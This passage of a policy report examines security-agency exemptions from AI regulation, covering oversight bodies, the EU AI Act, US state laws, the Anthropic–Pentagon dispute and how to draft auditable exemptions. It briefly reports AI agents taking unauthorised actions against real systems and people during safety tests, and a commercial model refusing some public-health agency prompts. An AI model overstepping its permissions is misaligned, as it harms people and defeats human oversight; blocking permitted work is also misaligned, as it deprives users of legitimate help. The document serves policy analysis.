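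Some agencies complied. In April 2026 the US Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short of the federal standard. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard details for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. Neither is a security agency, but in one case DHS also reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards.

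### Why the known cases give no rate

These cases became public because the secrecy failed. Olson found out about the financial tip because prosecutors charged him, and Schott because he could afford to sue. A driver whom police searched for an hour and released with a warning would probably never suspect that an algorithm was involved. Schott guesses that for every person who sues, there are a thousand like that driver, but he has no way to count them.

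Programmes can run for years before the public learns about them. The Border Patrol had been developing its pattern-flagging for about ten years before the Associated Press described it, and the Palantir programme in New Orleans lasted six years. Some programmes running today are probably still unknown to the public.

The sample also leaves out good conduct. Newspapers rarely investigate an agency that got a judge's approval, searched for a kidnapped child and deleted the data. Secrecy may also hide successes, and CBP could be right that its methods catch traffickers. The New York audits are not a random sample either, because the auditors choose the technologies that worry people most.

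The cases also come mostly from the United States, where records laws, lawsuits and a large press make exposure more likely. Few involve intelligence agencies, which have the broadest exemptions. That could mean these agencies behave better, or that their exclusion from the rules leaves fewer records to find.

The cases prove that misuse happens and show how. The few available rates, such as 206 extensions for 227 uses, come from rules that required every agency to report. These rates only measure how often agencies used an exemption. Finding out how many of the 206 extensions were justified would require reviewing the individual files.

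## Are there good reasons to exempt security work?

There are good reasons to keep some facts about security tools secret, and to let officers act first and get approval afterwards when a life is at stake. Good reasons to excuse an agency from testing whether its tools work are much harder to find. Governments, officials and scholars make five main arguments for exemptions, and most of them support narrower exemptions than those now in force.

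### Disclosure helps adversaries evade

An adversary who knows how a tool works may be able to avoid it. British agencies apply this reasoning strictly and refuse to confirm or deny who their informants are or what methods they use. As the law firm Irwin Mitchell (2026) explains the policy, either answer may damage national security. The agencies have to refuse consistently, because if MI5, the domestic security service, denied false rumours and stayed silent about true ones, people could infer from its silence that a rumour was true. Similarly, an agency that published the error rates of nine systems and withheld the tenth's would reveal something about the tenth.

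The argument is sound, but it covers fewer facts than agencies tend to claim. A reasonable test is whether someone who learned the fact could easily change their behaviour. A person who finds their name on a live watchlist can switch phones or leave the country. If smugglers knew which driving patterns Border Patrol software flags, they could drive differently. But Chicago published the inputs to one version of its risk score, and one of them was a person's age at their latest arrest, which they cannot change.

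Publishing an annual count of uses gives almost no help to people trying to evade surveillance, because they can't tell from a total whether they were searched for. For example, Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and they also pick up some Americans' messages. The intelligence agencies publish how often the FBI searches this material for information about Americans. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the number was 7,413 in 2025, up from 5,518 the year before.

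Publishing an overall error rate is nearly as harmless. A smuggler who learns that a tool is wrong nine times in ten still doesn't know whether it will flag him. More detailed disclosures can do harm. An agency could safely publish that a scanner misses 8% of weapons, but not that it misses ceramic knives, and a count of uses in one small town might expose a single investigation.

The argument also applies much more to sharing information with the public and foreign governments than with inspectors who have security clearance. Each extra inspector could leak information, but that only justifies limiting their number. An agency can also test a tool without revealing anything to adversaries if it keeps the results secret.

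### Delay costs lives

Police looking for a kidnapped child may lose a critical hour finding a judge. Routine paperwork also hinders security work. When the US surveillance court reviewed the FBI's rules in 2018, the bureau explained how requiring agents to identify and justify searches for Americans would affect its operations, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. The Dutch Court of Audit found in 2021 that a new intelligence law had weakened the intelligence services' operational strength, partly because the government had not worked out what the law's safeguards would require in practice.

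The best recent evidence on this cost concerns the FBI. Congress tightened the search rules in 2024, so each search for an American now goes through one review beforehand and two audits afterwards. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog, calculate in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) that these searches fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025. They think the reforms deterred unnecessary searches. But the government told them that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear for their careers also discouraged agents from searching, and the staff worry that agents could miss a threat as a result.

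That could happen, but we can't tell from a falling count whether it did. The FBI has admitted that in earlier years it improperly searched for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests, so presumably some of the searches it no longer runs would have been improper.

For a single urgent use, lawmakers can delay approval instead of abolishing it. Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, an official can issue an urgent interception warrant without a judge's approval, but must then inform a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who checks warrants. The commissioner has until the end of the third working day after the warrant was issued to decide. If the commissioner refuses, the interception must stop, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. The AI Act has a similar emergency rule for live face recognition, and neither rule makes officers wait.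 However, a later refusal can't undo a raid on the wrong house, so this works better for searches of data than for arrests.

Testing a tool takes months, but agencies rarely have to choose one within hours. Chicago used versions of its list from 2012 to 2019, which is too long to count as an emergency.

Skipping a test can do more harm than the delay it avoids, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agency expects one attempted attack a year and has a 50% chance of stopping it. A vendor offers software that would raise the chance to 70%. If the software works, testing it for three months before using it lets through an extra 0.05 attacks on average, a quarter of 0.2. But if the software is a dud that distracts analysts and lowers the chance to 40%, an agency that skips the test suffers an extra 0.1 attacks a year until somebody notices. If that takes seven years, the total is 0.7, or 14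 times the harm from the delay. Skipping the test then makes sense only if the software is more than 14 times as likely to work as to be a dud, and nothing in the record of police software supports odds that high.

The agency could halve the harm from delay by using the software in half its offices from the first day and comparing them with the rest. The calculation assumes that a test would reveal software that doesn't work, which is hard to do when attacks are rare.

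### Other bodies already oversee this work

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that the AI Act's exemptions would have little practical effect because national constitutional laws still protect people. But Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said that oversight usually begins after a violation, and that the people affected often can't complain or don't expect anyone to take them seriously.

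Whether existing oversight can replace AI rules depends on what the overseers see and what they check.

| Body | What it may see | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), UK | Warrant applications and agency files | Legality, including whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate |
| TIB and CTIVD, Netherlands | TIB sees requests to use intrusive powers, and CTIVD has access to the services' own systems | Legality, on similar grounds |
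| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, US | What the government files, including reports of its own violations | Legality under surveillance law and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), US | Classified files on counterterrorism programmes | Whether programmes respect civil liberties, and sometimes whether they work |

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees more than 600 public authorities, including police forces. According to its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, authorities obtained just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023 and inspectors carried out 386 inspections. Judicial Commissioners refused few applications for the more intrusive powers. IPCO takes this as a sign of careful applications and rigorous judges, but lax judges would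 also refuse few applications.

IPCO both succeeded and failed in its oversight of MI5 in the case of Agent X, a violent neo-Nazi informant. MI5 told courts that it had never confirmed or denied that he was an informant, but an MI5 officer had disclosed it to a BBC journalist, as ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* reports. IPCO's inspectors had concluded that MI5 had departed from its policy of neither confirming nor denying, but when they sent MI5 a draft report in February 2023, MI5 firmly denied it. According to BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, the draft contradicted MI5's false evidence, but the final version did not.

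In July 2025 the High Court concluded that MI5 had misled the courts and the Commissioner. IPCO then investigated properly, and its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct. The watchdog was able to establish the truth, but only after it had withdrawn a correct finding because MI5 disputed it. The secrecy policy made the false account harder to challenge, and it mattered a great deal that a journalist outside the system knew it was false.

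**The Netherlands.** The TIB decides before an operation whether a minister's permission to use an intrusive power is lawful, and the CTIVD reviews how the intelligence services use their powers. In 2020 the CTIVD found that the services were unlawfully keeping some bulk datasets they had obtained by hacking. Ministers declined to follow its advice to destroy them. Two years later the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained, and because the CTIVD's rulings on complaints are binding, it could order the services to delete five datasets. The CTIVD had full access in both cases, but it could not enforce its 2020 findings.

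**The US surveillance court** decides in secret each year whether the rules for Section 702 are lawful, and it must now hear from independent legal advisers when it does. It has no inspectors of its own. In 2018 it ruled against the FBI's search rules, partly because the bureau did not separately record searches for Americans. An appeals court upheld that part of the ruling, and the FBI began keeping the records. Both sides now quote annual counts that depend on those records.

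The same system missed an entire category of searches. An FBI filter let staff use a drop-down menu to pull up communications of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department later concluded that using it amounted to searching the raw data, and the FBI switched it off, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). A more favourable account by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that officials did not originally regard narrowing the results as a separate search.

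But as Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress, nobody had tracked or audited these searches, so the number of violations remains unknown. PCLOB's staff reported that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules from April to November 2024, but that rate can't include searches nobody logged.

In March 2026 the court approved the programme for another year. Citing press reports, the Brennan Center says the court found, in a ruling that is still classified, that the FBI was using another such filter and the NSA and CIA were using similar ones. The government published the previous year's ruling after 178 days, within the legal limit of 180. This year's deadline passed on 13 September without publication. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EPIC sued in November to force the ruling's release.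 Congress is considering whether to renew the law.

Of these bodies, PCLOB has come closest to testing effectiveness. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the board examined the classified case files that officials cited to defend the programme. In 2014 it reported that it could not find a single threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. A separate report the board published in 2014 found Section 702 valuable, so the board was not simply hostile to surveillance.

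This is the best evidence that an outside body can test a secret programme's effectiveness without exposing it. But the board no longer works as Congress designed it. In January 2025 the White House told its three Democratic members to resign or be fired. That left one member, Republican Beth Williams, on a five-seat board that needs three for a quorum. Two of the Democrats sued. A judge ruled in May 2025 that firing them was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

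The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a related case. In 2026 the justices held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the courts to protect the board.

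PCLOB still publishes staff reports, including a useful one on Section 702. But no board with a quorum voted on it, and its evidence of the programme's value is weaker than the 2014 standard. The staff note that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained NSA reporting from Section 702. That shows analysts rely on the programme, but not what they would have missed without it.

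The argument that existing oversight is enough therefore fails on accuracy, where AI rules would add most. Oversight bodies mostly check whether an agency may use a power, and don't routinely measure how accurate its software is. A judge deciding whether it is proportionate to search 100 travellers flagged by software needs to know whether the software is usually right about 40 of them or about one. If the agency is exempt from testing, the judge has to rely on the agency's own claims about accuracy.

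### The EU has no power over national security

The Treaty on European Union says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act's exclusion refers to that provision. If the EU has no power to regulate spy agencies, it doesn't matter whether its rules for them would be good.

Vogiatzoglou points out that the EU's Court of Justice has long read security exceptions narrowly, and she told Investigate Europe that a member state has to justify relying on one. The treaty would apply even if the AI Act didn't mention national security. Lawmakers often restate a limit for clarity, but governments fought hard for this clause, and it goes beyond the limit the court had set by covering private companies.

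Even if the governments are right about the treaty, their argument is only about who writes the rules. France or Spain could require its own intelligence service to test AI systems and show the results to a cleared inspector without breaching any EU treaty. A government that uses the competence argument in Brussels to explain why EU law lacks this duty still has to explain why its own law lacks it too.

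### Rivals are not bound by the same rules

The AI Act negotiations raised concerns about companies relocating as well as about treaties. In November 2023 the French delegation warned that, without wider permission to use these technologies, companies might move to "regions where fundamental rights did not play a role". American officials and companies make a similar argument about China.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects three premises behind the claim that a country should drop safety rules to beat its rivals: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that rules slow development, and that moving fast without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

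He disputes that a lead would last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That weakens the premise, but a lead of a few months could still decide the outcome of a cyber operation. He also argues that clear rules often help innovation, but much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation and may tell us little about an intelligence agency. The weakest premise is that speed without safeguards brings security, because it assumes that the untested tool works.

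Skipping tests can hurt a security agency even if its rivals don't have to test. Before the Second World War, the US Navy did almost no live testing of its main submarine torpedo, because the torpedoes were expensive and their new magnetic exploder was secret. The torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep and the exploders often failed, and the Navy took until late 1943 to fix the faults. Japan did not have to test its own weapons, but that did not help American submarines. Similarly, if a rival police force bought the forecasts that failed in Plainfield, another force would not fall behind by checking them first.

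The argument about rivals is stronger against bans than against tests. A country that bans its intelligence service from using a tool that works gives up an ability a rival may keep, so it needs to be sure the ban is worth that loss. The argument also supports keeping test results secret from foreign governments.

### What the five arguments justify

The arguments about evasion and rivals justify withholding live watchlists, detection rules that people could dodge, and detailed lists of a tool's weaknesses from the public. They don't justify withholding annual totals, or keeping an inspector with clearance from seeing the secret material.

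Only the argument about delay justifies exempting security work from testing, and only temporarily. In a real emergency, an agency may reasonably use a tool before checks on it are finished, as Article 46 of the AI Act already allows with a regulator's permission, but that justification ends when the emergency does.

The other two arguments justify neither. Even if the treaty argument is right, national parliaments could still impose the same duties, and the oversight argument relies on overseers who would need the test results themselves.

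## Do the lessons hold for advanced AI?

Some of the lessons hold. We can learn almost nothing about advanced AI from the crime statistics, because a model that writes software and summarises intelligence reports has little in common with a map of predicted burglaries. The record of how police forces behaved is more useful. They bought tools on vendors' claims, kept the evidence to themselves and relied on human review, and security agencies now use advanced AI under similar conditions. Rare disasters make the problem harder, because an agency can't wait and count them to learn how often they happen.

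### Exemptions in the rules on advanced models

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which developers train once and customers adapt to many tasks. Since August 2025, companies that put a new one on the EU market have had to document it. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

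The national security exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems but does not mention models. So a company that sells the same model to hospitals and a defence ministry has to evaluate the model, even though the targeting software the ministry builds on it falls outside the Act. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, writes that the Act excludes defence entirely, which is true of the ministry's software but not of the model it is built on. The exclusion doesn't clearly cover a version of the model trained only for the military, but a government could argue that EU law does not apply to it at all.

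*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models, so the other 19 had no such duty to exempt anyone from.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state. Three clauses favour federal security work:

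- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not assess the risk that a lawful military operation using its model kills many people.
- Developers can black out parts of what they publish to protect national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.
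- The law gives way wherever it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

California could not have regulated federal agencies directly, so some deference was unavoidable. But the contract clause is broad. It in effect lets an agency and a company write their own exemption in a document that the public may never see, whereas readers of a redacted document can at least see that something is missing.

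New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws regulate developers, so neither requires anything of an intelligence agency that uses a model.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

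None of the three is law, and it isn't clear whether any of them would cover a model built only for defence or intelligence agencies. That may depend on a routine definition. If the approval requirement applies to "releasing" a model, a company that supplies one only to the National Security Agency might never need approval.

Congress can also limit the military's own use of AI through the annual defence bill. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to put safeguards in the bill for 2027.

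### Developers' own rules, and the Anthropic dispute

Developers also set their own rules in usage policies, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with a model. Where the law exempts security work, these policies may be the only rules written for AI, and developers can relax them for governments.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude models, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

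Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude assigned risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring could not block anything. If an official had broken the rules, the evidence would have been in files the company could not open.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was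 not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

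The government's side has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. Voters can remove the officials who run a war but not Anthropic's executives. Vendor limits can also interfere with government work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

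Two courts have reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

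On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The same court had refused to suspend the designation in April, saying it would not lightly override the department's judgement during an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

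On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former US officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work.

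The cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Both sides in the California case accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers. Under a contract for "all lawful uses," the only limits are legal ones, mainly the Constitution and the surveillance statutes.

### Where the comparison holds

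The Pentagon's AI contracts have been about as hard to see as the New York police's vendor tests. In July 2025 the department signed deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept had to sue for the paperwork and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Only OpenAI's contract reflected work on a classified network.

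Those contracts also show how much the military relies on its vendors. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and the contracts provide for both sides to share information. A close relationship can help safety. Amodei's warnings about autonomous weapons drew on his knowledge of how his company's models fail, whereas PredPol kept a study of racial imbalance in its forecasts from its police customers. But the department was free to ignore Amodei's warnings, and Hegseth said Anthropic's rivals had never raised the same concerns.

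Police chiefs often bought software before anyone had tested it on the job. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, argues that the Pentagon is doing something similar. According to the proposal, a new weapon must pass safety reviews and independent testing before troops use it, but commercial AI bought for military use has no equivalent rules.

Anthropic did go through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude earned the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified work. But these checks assess whether a company and its servers can protect secrets, not how often the model misreads an intercepted message. A department could still certify a very secure system that gives bad answers.

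Human review is again the usual reassurance, but the court studies give reason to doubt it. Immigration officers barely changed how often they overrode their tool after it stopped recommending release altogether. Advanced AI makes the reviewer's job harder. A judge can compare a bail score, which is a single number, with the case file. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a supervisor who sees only the final report can't tell which step went wrong.

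Advanced AI also makes it easier to change what a system is used for. Chicago's police used a forecast of shooting victims to look for suspects. With a general-purpose model, an analyst can move from translating foreign broadcasts to profiling a neighbour by typing a different request. The agency buys nothing new, so no purchase or approval form records the change. A contract for all lawful uses approves any legal change of purpose in advance.

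### Where the comparison breaks down

Police forces bought separate products for a narrow job, but developers of advanced AI sell the same models to civilians and security agencies. Tests done for civilian customers can therefore also protect agencies that are exempt from testing. A flaw that an EU evaluation finds in a model is probably also in the copy an army uses.

However, the army's copy may differ in ways that matter. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, while the government version has only the limited scoring described above. The exemption has therefore changed what needs testing, because a test showing that the commercial product refuses to help with a cyberattack is weak evidence of how a version meant to assist with one would behave.

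Advanced AI models also change much faster than police software did, so evaluations of them would go out of date sooner. Chicago was already using version five of its list when RAND published its evaluation of version one. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that 90% of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department expected to move the rest by October, onto rival models tuned for military use. A two-year evaluation that began in January would have described a model the department no longer used. Some tests of advanced AI are much quicker than a crime trial, though, since an evaluator can give a model a thousand practice cases in a day.

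Officials may also find it harder to do without suppliers of advanced AI. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 and continued policing without it. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security, it still required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could switch because other companies offered comparable models. If only one or two did, an agency might hesitate to report a serious fault in a product it couldn't replace.

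### How little a clean record proves

Philadelphia's patrol trial had trouble producing clear results because each district had only a few crimes to count. For catastrophic AI failures, such as an agent shutting down part of a power grid, everyone hopes the count will be zero, but a count of zero is weak evidence of safety.

Suppose each use of a model has a probability p of ending in disaster, and the uses are independent. The probability that n uses all go well is (1−p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

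(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. An official who says "we have used it a hundred times and nothing went wrong" has therefore ruled out only disaster rates above about 3%. The true rate could be zero, but an agency would need 30,000 uses without a disaster to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share d of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(n × d).

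| Uses with no known failure | Upper bound if every failure comes to light | Upper bound if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Secrecy weakens an agency's own evidence as well as the public's. People would notice a blackout, but they might not notice if a model wrongly put thousands of travellers on a watchlist. Similarly, most drivers caught up in the Border Patrol's "whisper stops" never learned why police had pulled them over.

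A clean record is also weaker evidence of future performance if the model or the situation changes. An agency that replaces its model after 1,000 clean uses can't simply count those uses as evidence for the new one. And 1,000 days without an attack reveal little about how the model will perform when a foreign intelligence service tries to trick it.

Testing before use avoids part of this problem, because testers can create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests of their abilities. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. These tests produced usable counts quickly, although they also show that testers need to contain what they test. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment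 language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a member of Congress tried to add containment language to the act after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, so agencies also need records of what goes wrong in use. Records of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are more common than disasters. If a disaster happens once in 100,000 uses and a near miss once in 500, an agency that uses the model 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing a disaster and an 86% chance of seeing at least one near miss. But Schwab and colleagues report that researchers who compared SB 53 with the EU's rules found no duty to report near misses.

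*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system that would catch them. Before deploying an advanced model publicly, a developer would write down each claim in its argument that the model does not threaten national security, along with the evidence for it. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find software vulnerabilities, it would have to report a single case of an amateur using the model to find one. The proposal covers public deployment, so a model that ran only on a classified network would need a separate, similar rule.

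### The view that the analogy fails

One could object that advanced AI is more capable than police software was. PredPol's formula fits on one line, and Chicago's first list used two facts about each person. Today's models do skilled work in many fields, so a security agency may lose a great deal by waiting to test them before use. In the earlier example of software for stopping attacks, skipping the test made sense only if the software was more than 14 times as likely to work as to be a dud. Nobody had grounds to think PredPol was that likely to work, but an official could reasonably think so of a leading model for a task like translating documents.

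This objection is right about such tasks, where staff can check the output and mistakes usually do little harm. It is much weaker for picking out dangerous people. Suppose a model screens a million travellers, one of whom is planning an attack. It catches 99% of attackers and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, far better than any police tool described here. It would still flag about 1,000 innocent people along with the attacker. A more capable model may not do much better, because booking records and old phone calls may not contain anything that distinguishes the attacker from everyone else.

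Ortega instead compares AI to nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people. These fields are probably a better guide than policing to how much harm AI could do. But they don't support exempting anyone from tests, because they have some of the strictest rules on safety and incident reporting, and nuclear regulators inspect plants whose security plans are secret.

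A defence ministry also has engineers, test ranges and classified laboratories that a city police department lacks, so it may be much better at finding faults by itself. We can reasonably expect it to make fewer basic mistakes than Los Angeles made with its patrol data. But the US Navy had expert engineers before the Second World War, and it still sent submarines to sea with torpedoes it had hardly tested.

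## How could a security exemption be written so that its use can be checked?

An exemption can protect an agency's secrets and still let an outside inspector check how officials used it. The inspector needs a record of who claimed the exemption and why, and access to test results even if the public can't see them. Nearly all the necessary provisions already exist, but they are spread across the laws of several countries.

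### What the exemption covers

A law can exempt a whole agency or only certain activities. Listing agencies is simpler, because it is clear whether an agency such as MI5 is on the list, but it also exempts software unrelated to secrets, such as a program that sorts job applications. The AI Act exempts activities, but does not require an official to claim the exemption. Requiring a signed certificate for each exempt system would fix this, and British ministers can already sign exemption certificates under data protection law.

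Several groups have asked for narrower wording. In *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law drafted a new scope article while the Act was still being negotiated. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan wants its government to define national security uses narrowly and separate them clearly from criminal investigation. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* argues that American security agencies should meet the same baseline standards as other federal agencies, with narrow, public modifications where a specific need justifies them.

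Lawmakers also have to choose which duties to lift. The need for secrecy can justify lifting the duty to publish, but if the duty to test is lifted, the evidence never exists and no lawsuit can produce it. The AI Act's closed register for police systems and California's rule on redacted documents are two models for allowing secrecy without an exemption from testing.

A closed register would still leave plaintiffs relying on the inspector, because they could not see it themselves. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that secrecy puts training data, decision processes and surveillance uses beyond plaintiffs' reach.

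### Approval and expiry

An agency that classifies its own tools can exempt itself from the rules, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it decided that ELITE was not high-impact. Requiring outside approval is meant to prevent this. Under Britain's "double lock", a minister signs the most intrusive surveillance warrants and a judge must then approve them. Danes je nov dan wants Slovenian law to specify how police get permission to use face recognition on recorded footage and what they must do if they are refused.

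France tried a fuller set of safeguards for the 2024 Olympics. A 2023 law let police and transport operators run AI on security-camera footage, but only to detect eight kinds of event, such as fires, abandoned objects and dangerous crowding. It banned face recognition. Permits lasted a month, and the data protection regulator, CNIL, made nine inspections. The scheme was due to end on 31 March 2025, and CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?* explains that only a new law could extend it. Approval was the weak point, because in Paris the police prefect signed the permit and the police prefecture was one of the four users.

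A committee with an independent chair evaluated the trial, and the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) summarises its findings. The software was fairly good at detecting intruders and overcrowding, and very bad at detecting fires and people who had fallen. Across 47 deployments and about 800 cameras, its alerts led to eight interventions on the ground. The senators judged these results too limited to justify either keeping the software or dropping it, and recommended a longer trial. Few events other than the Games had lasted more than three days, and the software had less to add during the Games because so many officers were present.

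The end date therefore produced an honest evaluation, but the evaluation did not determine what happened next. Parliament let the trial run until 2027. The government then proposed extending it to 31 December 2030, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Socialist deputies replied in a counter-amendment that the known results should have ended the trial, and mentioned that car headlights had set off the software. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, lists AI video surveillance among the measures in a security law that the Constitutional Council upheld almost entirely that summer.

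For renewal to depend on evidence, the law would have to set in advance what the tool must achieve and who measures it. The senators took a step toward this by recommending that the law guarantee the committee's independence and that users help define the performance measures.

An expiry date can also fail to stop a power when existing approvals outlast it. Section 702, an American surveillance power, lapsed on 12 June 2026 for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008. Collection continued because the surveillance court's yearly approval runs until March 2027 (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026). By 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to renew the power through the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The expiry date did give critics some leverage, as senators won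 a declassification deal in the spring before the House passed a short extension (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). A drafter who wants a power to stop on its expiry date should make existing approvals end that day too.

### Records, counts and access

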